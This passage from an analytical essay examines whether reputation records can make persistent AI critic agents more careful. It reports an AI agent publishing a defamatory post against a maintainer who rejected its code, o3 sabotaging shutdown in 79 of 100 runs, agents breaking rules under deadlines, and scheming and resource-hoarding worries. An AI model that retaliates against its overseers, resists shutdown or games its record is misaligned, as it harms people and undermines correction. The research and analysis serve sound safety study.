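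In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that agents can behave very differently depending on the model they use. An owner could earn good ratings with an expensive model, switch to a cheap one and keep the ratings. A related proposal, Ethereum's *ERC-8217*, lets an owner tie an agent's registration to another token, such as a collectible character. Whoever buys the character gains control of the agent's identity and ratings, but not necessarily of the model used to earn them.

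In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in late January to 13 May 2026. They also looked for Sybils, accounts that pose as independent reviewers but appear to act together.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
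| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once Sybil ratings are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The contracts stop owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open another account for almost nothing and rate the agent from there. The contracts also accept ratings of almost any size. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single rating of (n + 1)t − nm moves the average to any chosen value t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

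Honest ratings are hard to combine too. Under the same label, "review", some reviewers scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100, and several hundred "ratings" on Base were amounts of revenue. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that more than 98% of the feedback records on the three blockchains include neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On a site run by Quicknode, a blockchain company, one reviewer gave an agent 89 for "accuracy" after checking its registration and that it responded. The reviewer's description of the work doesn't mention testing any of the agent's answers.

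The specification warns that simple averages are open to this kind of abuse. It relies on other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, and it describes a separate registry for independent checks of an agent's work. By mid-May, Xiong and colleagues had found no such services and no live version of the registry.

These ratings are meant to guide clients, and the standard doesn't require anyone to show them to the model. Xiong and colleagues studied whether the ratings were reliable but not whether agents behaved differently after receiving them.

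### Five thousand agents and a shared memory

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built a rating service called Cairn that is harder to manipulate. An agent looks up a tool, data source or other agent before using it, then submits a rating from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) with its reasons. The published score is

c × μ + (1 − c) × 0.5, with c = n/(n + 3).

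Here n is the total weight of the ratings, each of which loses half its weight every three days. The average rating, μ, includes one imaginary rating of 0 and one of 1, so a few real ratings can't push it to an extreme. A new entry's score starts at 0.5, and a single rating of 0 lowers it only to 0.458.

The rapid decay suits a web service that might break overnight, but it would erase most of a critic's record. Even with a perfect rating every week, the migration critic's score would never exceed about 0.56. Its confidence value, c, would peak just below 0.3, the level at which Cairn starts to recommend an entry. An operator that waits 90 days for each result would need ratings to keep counting for many months.

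Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations where some agents lied, colluded or slandered others. Cairn identified liars almost perfectly when clients chose partners at random. When clients refused to use agents with low scores, its score on a measure that combines missed liars and false accusations fell from 1.00 (perfect) to 0.07. Clients had stopped using the suspected liars, so no new evidence against them came in. A company that drops a critic after a few bad results has the same problem, because it won't learn whether the critic was poor or unlucky.

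Slander caused few false accusations while the slanderers were a minority, but the system failed suddenly once honest raters lost their majority. Another test used 933 real ratings of tools and data sources to measure how well agents could find an entry by describing their task. The right entry appeared in the first five results 34% of the time if most of its ratings were bad, compared with 72% for other entries. Descriptions of failures tend to resemble the task less than descriptions of successes do. A critic that searches its notes this way could miss the past failures it most needs to know about.

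The field study took place on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Chard and colleagues chose the 5,000 most active commenters and had a language model, Gemma 4 31B, rate about three comments from each, for 14,966 ratings in total. 73% of the agents averaged above 0.65, and about 10% averaged below 0.35. The low scorers were mostly careless or self-promoting, not hostile. Gemma rated them 0.73 for good faith but 0.23 for reasoning. It also found 18 attempts to slip instructions to any AI reading the comments.

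The scores were almost uncorrelated with Moltbook's own measures of popularity. The correlation was 0.03 with upvotes and 0.02 with karma, the site's running total for each account. Median karma was 117 for agents with low scores and 116 for those with high scores. An operator that ranked critics by popularity would therefore learn little about their reasoning, at least as this judge measured it.

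A second model, Claude Sonnet, re-rated 3,306 of the comments, and its ratings largely matched the originals (correlation 0.85). But two language models can favor the same kinds of comments, and the study didn't check the ratings against later events, as forecast scoring does. It also didn't test whether the agents behaved differently after being rated.

### Separate records for separate skills

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose giving each agent a separate "reputation card" for each kind of task and counting a success for more if a stricter check confirmed it. In their example, two agents are candidates for an important security audit. The first has completed 500 debugging tasks, with a 92% success rate in automated tests, and a handful of security tasks checked only by scanners. The second has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, with an 85%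 success rate on the audits according to expert reviewers. The proposed system would rank the second candidate higher, whereas a single overall score would probably put the first ahead.

The cards would also determine how much access an agent gets, how closely people check its work and how large a deposit it must make. For the migration critic, a comparison of the databases on day 90 would count for much more than a team member's approval on the day of the review.

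Nobody has yet tested the design. Chishti and colleagues leave open how to measure the strictness of a check, how newcomers should earn their first cards, and how to stop agents and checkers from colluding. A card entry would list the agent, the task, the type of check, the result and the date, but not the model. Unless the operator added the model, an agent could keep its cards after a model upgrade, much as it keeps its ratings under ERC-8004.

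### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The most widely discussed case of an agent reacting to criticism of its work began in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a code change submitted by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the first of his four posts about the case, explains that matplotlib required a human who understood any new code to be involved. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners, and later decided that the improvement wasn't worth making.

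A post of about 1,100 words then appeared on the agent's website, accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. It cited his past contributions to call him a hypocrite and included invented details. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back" and "Public records matter". The agent later published an apology, but the first post stayed online.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), OpenClaw stores an agent's memories in local files and its personality in another file, called SOUL.md. The program works with models from many companies, so an agent can keep the same personality when its model changes. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh quotes the default file's invitation for the agent to rewrite it: "This file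 is yours to evolve."

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later and shared what they said was its SOUL.md, which The Shamblog reproduces. The file described the agent as "a scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down" for when it was right. It also said that the agent started each session fresh and that its files were its memory. The operator had asked the agent to blog often. Its files, name, website and GitHub account persisted while the operator rotated between models from several companies.

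The operator says that nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh and that nobody read the post before it appeared. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that this is true. Even if it is, he isn't sure whether the operator or the agent wrote the combative lines in SOUL.md, and the operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" appeared. He gives a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI.

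The activity log in another post on The Shamblog supports the view that a machine was doing the work. The account was active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the case at the time, also thought the agent was responding autonomously. But the operator could contact the agent throughout, so the log doesn't rule out a short message from them. The operator's version of events is unverified, and they had good reason to play down their own part.

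Even if the agent acted alone, the attack is weak evidence that it cared about its reputation. By its own account, this was its first contribution to matplotlib, so it had little standing there to lose. It had instructions to push back, and its training data probably included many angry posts by people whose code had been rejected. A model could have written the attack just by following those instructions and imitating those posts. Testing whether the lasting identity mattered would require rejecting the same model's code many times, with and without a name and history to protect, while keeping its other instructions the same.

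The case is still a useful warning for designers of critics. They hope that a critic with a reputation will press an unwelcome objection by giving better evidence. If the attack was autonomous, it shows that an agent with a lasting persona may instead attack the person who overruled it, even without instructions to be malicious. An operator can reduce this risk by sending a critic's objections only to the people who choose the plan, and by keeping its past results in its memory without any grand description of who it is.

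It is also unclear whether the agent learned anything from the reaction. As far as Shambaugh could tell, it didn't attack anyone else, and it kept submitting code to other projects. The operator reported telling it only that it "should act more professional". That message, the angry replies and a switch of model could each explain the apology. Shambaugh also estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, so the reaction wasn't entirely a punishment.

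### Why these records say little about motives

Companies that use agent memory report large improvements. Harvey, a legal AI company, told Anthropic that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in its own tests once they used dreaming. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes another customer who reported 97% fewer errors on the first attempt. Harvey's agents had remembered ways around problems with particular file types and tools, which would help even an agent with no interest in its record. Neither customer describes a control group that would separate this benefit from any effect of having a record to protect.

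A stable name can also hide a change of model. If a critic objects less often after a run of false alarms, it may be responding to its record, or its operator may have upgraded the model. The number of separate agents can be uncertain too. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* cites an investigation by the security company Wiz that found only about 17,000 people behind Moltbook's agents, or one person for every 88 agents. Shambaugh mentions an early estimate that 54% of the site's activity came from people posing as AI, so some ratings of "agents" may describe their owners.

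The people who write these records often have something to gain from them. Anthropic chooses which customers to quote, and owners of agents benefit from good ratings. MJ Rathbun's operator, though anonymous, had a reputation to protect. Shambaugh was the target of the attack, though he published the agent's activity data and set out the evidence against his preferred explanation. Careless reporting can distort a record too. Shambaugh found that an Ars Technica article about the case attributed quotations to him that he had never written, and the publication later admitted that an AI tool had invented them.

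A company could avoid most of these problems in a trial of its own critics. It would keep the same model throughout, give every critic the same factual notes, and show only a randomly chosen half of the critics their own past scores. Staff with no stake in the release would record the outcomes without knowing which critics had seen their scores.

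## Real stakes or only a longer episode

If a trial like that found that critics reviewed plans more carefully when they could see their own scores, people would still disagree about why. The critics might have something to lose, or they might only have read a longer set of instructions.

### The longer-episode argument

Suppose the migration critic reviews 50 plans in a year and loads a ledger of its past results before each one. This can be described equally well as 50 tasks joined by a memory or as one task in 50 parts, with the ledger as the only working notes kept between parts. Nothing in the software makes one description more accurate than the other. On this argument, persistence only gives the critic a longer episode.

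Suppose the critic is a model with fixed weights. Let x be a plan and m the ledger that the critic loads with it. The weights determine π(a | x, m), the probability that the critic responds with review a. The ledger affects the critic's conduct only if some other ledger, m′, would have led to a different probability for the same plan. But training fixed the whole function π before the operator wrote the first entry, so the ledger can only bring out responses that the model already has. If nothing in the model responds to news that a warning proved wrong, an entry reporting this will affect its reviews no more than irrelevant text would.

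Describing persistent stakes as only a longer episode proves little by itself. A human career is also one long stretch of behaviour with memory across the gaps, and people still care about their reputations because they arrive at work already wanting pay and respect. Whether a model has real stakes depends on how it is already disposed to respond to its record.

A critic might react to past ledger entries, for example by checking rare records more closely after reading that it once missed them. It might also anticipate future entries and take more care now because of what the ledger will show on day 90. The ledger is empty at the critic's first review, so only anticipation can make it press an unwelcome objection then.

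### Context, training episode and career

Whether a model anticipates the next entry depends partly on its training. Three periods are easy to confuse here: the context, which lasts for one run; the training episode, over which training adds up reward; and the career, which is the whole series of reviews the model does once deployed.

*Scheming AIs* (2023), which examines whether AI systems might feign good behaviour in training to gain power later, warns that the real training episode may be longer than what a developer calls an "episode". A developer may use the word for one chess game or one conversation, although training also rewards the model for effects on later ones. In the paper's example, an agent can take 1 unit of reward each day or give 10 units to the agent that runs the next day. A critic faces a similar choice when annoying the team today would give a later run a better record.

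In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested simple learners on a game of this kind. They call an incentive "present" if acting on it would improve performance, "revealed" if the learner would learn to act on it with enough training, and "pursued" if the learner does act on it. Ordinary training on immediate reward usually taught the learner to take the reward for itself. But Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings, sometimes produced learners that gave about 90% of the time, even when it was set to ignore later rewards. An outer loop that replaced the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% could also reveal the long-term incentive.

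An operator that keeps the critic with the better record on day 90 and retires the other is running an outer loop too. Repeating this selection many times, with copies and small variations, could produce critics that invest in their records even though no training run rewarded them for it. With two critics and one choice a quarter, the selection pressure would be slight.

Most companies would start with a model trained on single tasks and give it a persistent record only once it is deployed. The model then has an incentive to protect its record, but it was never trained to act on that incentive. Any response has to come from instructions, from human writing about people who guard their reputations, or from an aim that happens to extend beyond the training episode. *Scheming AIs* gives the example of a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes, which might learn to want gold coins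 over all time because both aims earned the same reward in training. Nobody can tell in advance whether a given model will extend its aims in this way, so the operator has to measure how it responds to the record.

A developer could instead train the critic on whole careers, with each training episode containing 50 reviews and a ledger. Training would then directly reinforce conduct that protects the critic's record. It would also reinforce anything else that increases reward over the 50 reviews, such as agreeing with the other critics or striking a bargain with the proposer. The critic would simply have a longer episode, which would encourage the planning across tasks that episodic designs try to avoid.

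Even then, training may cover a shorter period than the critic's actual use. If the critic is trained over 50 reviews and the company uses it for 500, its training doesn't determine how it will behave after the 50th. The model may also measure time in steps or words instead of days, so a 90-day wait might count only as the dozen reviews in between.

### Eight preconditions for a reputation

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that language-model agents lack what a reputation needs. They describe reputation as a loop in which others observe an agent's conduct, reward or punish the agent, and keep a record under its name. The record determines who will trust the agent with work, and that work produces more conduct to judge. They list eight preconditions for this loop and trace them all to the human body, which lasts, suffers and is hard to copy.

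The paper then describes four features of language-model agents that defeat the preconditions. An agent is assembled from parts such as a model, a prompt, tools and a memory, and its owner can replace any of them without changing its name. Its persona is a role that a new prompt can switch and a long conversation can erode. Its memory sits outside the fixed weights, where other people can wipe or falsify it. And anyone can copy or replace the agent at almost no cost. The paper's title comes from a comparison with dissociative identity disorder. On this comparison, rating an agent is like giving a credit score to a person whose separate identities take turns to act.

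Hu and colleagues are mainly concerned with unfamiliar agents on the open internet. A critic inside one company is an easier case.

| Precondition | Problem on the open internet | Inside one operator's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Owners can change the model behind a name | Met if the operator fixes the model, prompt and tools, and starts a new record when they change |
| Behavioural continuity | Personas drift, and providers update models silently | Mostly met with a fixed model and short, fresh runs |
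| Iteration | A different agent may turn up next time | Met, because the operator decides how many reviews the critic gets |
| Memory | Others can wipe or poison it | Met for a ledger that the critic can read but not edit |
| Observability | An agent may behave well only when watched | Partly met, because a warning that the team heeds may never resolve |
| Sanction sensitivity | The agent feels no loss and its weights don't change | In doubt |
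| Costly identity | New names are almost free | Met, because the critic can't create names |
| Social learning | Each agent sees only its own context | Met if critics read about one another's results and respond to them |

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes securing an agent's identity on an open market by tying it cryptographically to the model that is running. A company that runs its own critic can get most of the benefit by storing the model version and prompt with every forecast, if its supplier lets it fix the version.

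Hu and colleagues want any change to an agent's model, prompt, tools or memory to trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation. Taken literally, this rule would erase a critic's track record whenever the critic added a note to its own files. They acknowledge that it is hard to decide how fine-grained the rule should be. An operator might start a new record for a new model or prompt but keep the old one when only the notes change.

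Even if a critic can't take a new name to escape its record, its operator can still reset it, and a team that dislikes the critic's warnings may ask for a fresh one. This is another reason not to let the team under review choose its critic.

Sanction sensitivity is the hardest condition to meet. Hu and colleagues say it requires that losing reputation hurts, and they cite research showing that social exclusion activates a brain region also involved in physical pain. They imagine a "virtual jail" in which an agent's context records that it has been punished. The agent may write remorsefully about its offence, but it loses the lesson when the context resets.

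In a company's pipeline, the critic can keep the lesson because the operator can reload its record for every run. Hu and colleagues object that such a memory is really someone else's database, but a track record should be kept by someone other than the critic. The thought experiment shows that the penalty doesn't change the weights, but a critic that rereads its record before each run may still behave differently from one that has no record.

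### Replies that concede the in-house case

Some of the objections that Hu and colleagues consider hold for an in-house critic, even if their replies are right about the open internet. One objection is that the operator could be held responsible. They agree that this works while somebody identifiable runs the agent, but expect it to fail as chains of delegation lengthen and when agents have no owner. Another objection points to online marketplaces, and they reply that manufacturers are liable for their products and that goods don't change silently. A company's critic has an identifiable operator, and a fixed model doesn't change silently either.

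One reply to the claim that models are becoming more stable is that stability belongs to a particular configuration, not to the agent. That is fair, but a company can keep a separate record for each configuration. Another objection is that a model that kept learning in use would drift away from its past record. People also change as they learn, and an operator can give old results less weight.

Corporations have no bodies, yet their reputations matter. Hu and colleagues answer that a corporation has people behind it who lose money, jobs or liberty when it misbehaves. An AI critic also has people behind it, so the two cases differ less sharply than Hu and colleagues suggest. But the people behind the critic often want the release to go ahead. Their stake may keep the company honest with its customers without giving the critic any reason to stand up to the company.

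Their best reply answers the objection that human identity is fluid too. Nobody can run copies of a person in parallel or restore a person to an earlier state. Being able to copy and reset a critic does change what a penalty could mean for it, even if its operator controls everything else.

Hu and colleagues would replace reputation with constraints set in advance. Software would confirm which configuration is running, monitor the agent's actions and stop it when it departs from its declared behaviour. This suits agents that might do something harmful, but a critic is more likely to fail by keeping quiet, which a monitor can't block. The operator could instead require the critic to give a probability for every plan, so that even a critic that raises no objection makes a forecast the operator can score.

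### If conduct follows the record

According to the functional reply, the longer-episode argument is correct but doesn't matter. If a critic reliably takes more care because of its record, the check works, regardless of what the critic feels or how we divide up its episodes.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) offers a definition that makes this testable. Roughly, an agent is sensitive to a sanction if

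p(act | situation, memory of the sanction) < p(act | situation),

where the memory is of someone doing something similar and meeting with that sanction. On this account, a sanction is a piece of social information whose meaning the agent has learned, so the definition doesn't require pain. It also covers learning from penalties that fell on others. But it describes only a reaction to past sanctions, and a critic with an empty ledger needs to anticipate one.

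Some models do respond to stated consequences, though not always in the intended direction. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required a certified supplier, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the requirement firmly and mentioned no fine, ten of the models complied every time. Adding an unlikely fine of $2,400 cut compliance from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. With a likely fine of $7,200, Gemini returned to 100%. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time with or without the small fine.

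Okamoto and colleagues explain this by comparison with a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, because they came to treat the fine as a price. If an operator tells a critic that it will lose 1% of next month's work for missing a fault, the critic might likewise decide that carelessness is worth the loss.

When the rule was worded neutrally and the fine was small, telling the assistant that another company had been fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini. These results suggest that a sentence in the prompt can be enough for agents to learn from one another's punishment, although Hu and colleagues say they can't because they share no social world.

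The fines fell on the employer, however, so the experiment shows how models weigh harm to a company, not harm to their own standing. Deadlines also outweighed almost every other factor. When an employee said that the purchase was urgent, under the same neutral wording and small fine, no model obeyed the law more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to obey the law regardless of the user's request restored full compliance only in Qwen. A critic usually has to object when a team is in a hurry, so the functional reply is weakest when a company most needs it to hold.

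In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), letting agents punish one another in a contribution game also did not increase cooperation at any model size tested, although such punishment sustains cooperation among people. The paper tested the same costly penalty under four labels, including "fee" and "punishment", and the results suggested that its cost, not its name, lowered contributions.

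Asking a critic whether its record matters to it won't settle whether the stakes are real. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can endorse a claim about its identity when nothing in its underlying state makes the claim true. A critic could similarly write that it values its reputation without ever consulting its track record.

### An interest that comes before the office

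The officials Madison described wanted income, honour and power before they took office, and the constitution only had to use those motives. A persistent AI critic may have no motives until its operator starts it. If it protects its record because the prompt tells it to, that motive is no stronger than the prompt's instruction to find faults, which it was supposed to support, and anyone who can edit the prompt can remove both.

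This objection goes further than the longer-episode argument because it applies even if the ledger changes the critic's conduct. An official under pressure has reasons to resist, and the person applying the pressure can't delete them. But when a manager adds "this must ship on Friday" to a critic's prompt, that sentence has the same standing as the one about the critic's record. The purchasing experiment suggests that the critic would often put the deadline ahead of its record.

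The contrast with people is only partial. Professionals acquire much of their pride on the job, and models acquire some tendencies in training, before any operator deploys them. One is the reward-seeking that researchers measured in OpenAI's o3. A critic could bring such a tendency to its role much as a judge brings ambition, but a reward-seeking critic would be only as outspoken as it thought the grader wanted.

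People who bring an interest to an office also have that interest outside it. Madison could accept ambitious officials because other ambitious officials would hold them back. In an AI critic, an aim that the operator didn't write and can't delete is close to what safety researchers try to keep out of AI systems. A more independent interest would withstand pressure better but would also be harder to contain. This seems to be the central difficulty in giving critics the kind of stake Madison relied on.

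### Critics that own resources

In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose a possible source for such an interest, the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. This is a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. An AI manager would control it through a secret digital key and could give other AI systems limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100.

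They start from the idea that a penalty must reach the agent whose aims it is supposed to affect. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as either one succeeds, only punishing both will work. A proposer and critic built on the same model could be like the twins in the second case. If so, cutting the critic's budget while the proposer prospers would achieve little.

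A-corps are supposed to solve this without anyone having to work out each model's goals. An AI agent needs computing time to run, whatever its goals. A manager therefore has reason to guard the A-corp's assets and to share control only with systems that have the same goals. Managers that choose badly will lose money until they can't pay for computing. The A-corps that survive should behave like single agents with coherent aims, including in how they respond to fines.

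A critic's A-corp might earn computing time for good forecasts and lose it for bad ones. This would partly answer the Madisonian objection, since almost any lasting goal would give the critic an interest in its budget. But a critic whose only goal is to review the current plan has no use for computing time next month. Selection might address this by removing critics that squander their budgets, though it would also favour models that hoard resources for purposes nobody intended.

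Ownership is another problem because, as Arbel and his co-authors note, an owner whose wishes differ from the AI's might take all the assets as dividends and wind up the A-corp. If the company under review owns its critic's A-corp, it controls the critic's pay, which is the kind of dependence Madison warned against. Arbel and his co-authors suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might instead pay its AI managers a salary by letting them spend some of the assets on their own goals. That would give a critic an interest from outside its office, and the company would be funding goals it hadn't chosen.

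One worry is that an AI might behave well only until it had enough resources to stop. One answer is that legal ownership would keep its assets where courts could see and confiscate them, and would make lawful trade more attractive than going rogue. This answer is less convincing the more the AI expects to win a fight.

Arbel and his co-authors also suggest training whole A-corps instead of individual models, which would make the training episode closer in length to the career. Hu and colleagues welcome the proposal as a complement to their own, but point out that it rearranges liability without making the agent itself face the consequences of its reputation. The case for A-corps still rests on theory and an analogy with human firms.

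### Tests that could separate the views

The longer-episode argument is consistent with any response the model already has, so no prediction follows from it alone. Tests can show what kind of response that is. A critic might simply follow text about its record as an instruction, as a sceptic would expect from a model trained on single tasks. It might track the consequences of its conduct, which is enough to support the functional reply. Or it might have an interest of its own, which a Madisonian would look for but not expect to find. Hu and colleagues would expect no dependable pattern once the prompt or context changed.

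| Test | Follows the text | Tracks consequences | Has an interest of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the consequence but not the wording | No change | More care when more depends on the record | More care when something it wants depends on the record |
| Remove reminders | Care fades | Care lasts if it can still find the ledger | It looks for the ledger unasked |
| Offer a costly way to protect the record | Pays if told to, whatever the price | Pays up to what its standing is worth | May pay even against instructions |
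| Announce a reset or a copy | Changes only if the instructions do | Less care before a reset, no change before a copy | Depends on what it counts as itself |
| Move to a new domain | Care depends on the new instructions | Care follows if the ledger still counts | Care follows the interest |

A critic with a fresh context learns about consequences only by reading, so it is difficult to change the consequence without changing the wording. Okamoto and colleagues varied the rule's phrasing separately from the fine, but each fine was described in its own sentence, and its size and likelihood changed together. An operator could instead give every critic the same instructions and a table of 40 past reviews, with the score for each and the amount of work that followed. In one version of the table, better scores would lead to more work, while in the other the same figures would be shuffled so that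 scores made no difference. A critic that reviews more carefully after reading the first version than after reading the second is tracking the consequence.

To test whether the critic depends on reminders, the operator could leave the ledger in a folder, remove every mention of it from the prompt, and record whether the critic opens it. In the marketplace experiment, merchants without a lasting warning soon went back to inventing product features, which is consistent with the model following the most recent text.

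Suppose the ledger wrongly lists an old warning as a false alarm, and the critic can prove the mistake only by using between 1% and 50% of its computing budget for today's review. If the critic takes the entry's consequences into account, the largest share it will give up should rise with the amount of future work that depends on the entry. The operator could also test, in a sealed system, whether the critic would alter the entry dishonestly, which would show that it has a stake, but an undesirable one.

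The offer should be genuine where possible. *Scheming AIs* recommends "honest tests" because a capable model may see through a trap. These tests arrange the model's real options so that it does best by showing what it wants. If the critic never gives anything up to accept the offer, that doesn't prove it has no stake. As Krueger and colleagues point out, a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because it lacks the ability or the training, or by chance.

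Secretly copying the critic's memory would reveal nothing, because with the same weights, a run that loads a perfect copy of the ledger is exactly as likely to take any given action as one that loads the original. To learn anything, the operator has to tell the critic beforehand that the ledger will be erased, or that a copy of the critic will continue with it.

Whether retirement penalizes a critic depends on what the critic counts as itself. *How to Count AIs* cites experiments by Palisade Research in which o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. In a discussion of *The Artificial Self*, a commenter suggested that an assistant which regards later versions as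 itself would probably be delighted to be shut down for an upgrade. Retirement would not be a penalty for such a critic, but losing its ledger might be.

The operator could change the domain by moving the critic from migrations to supplier contracts, and tell half the copies that contract reviews won't count towards their record. A critic that cares about its record should take more care when the reviews count. The operator should also make it easy to score well without being useful, for example by letting the critic choose which clauses to forecast and rewarding only accuracy. A critic that cares about sound contracts would still examine the difficult clauses, while one that cares only about its record would choose the predictable ones.
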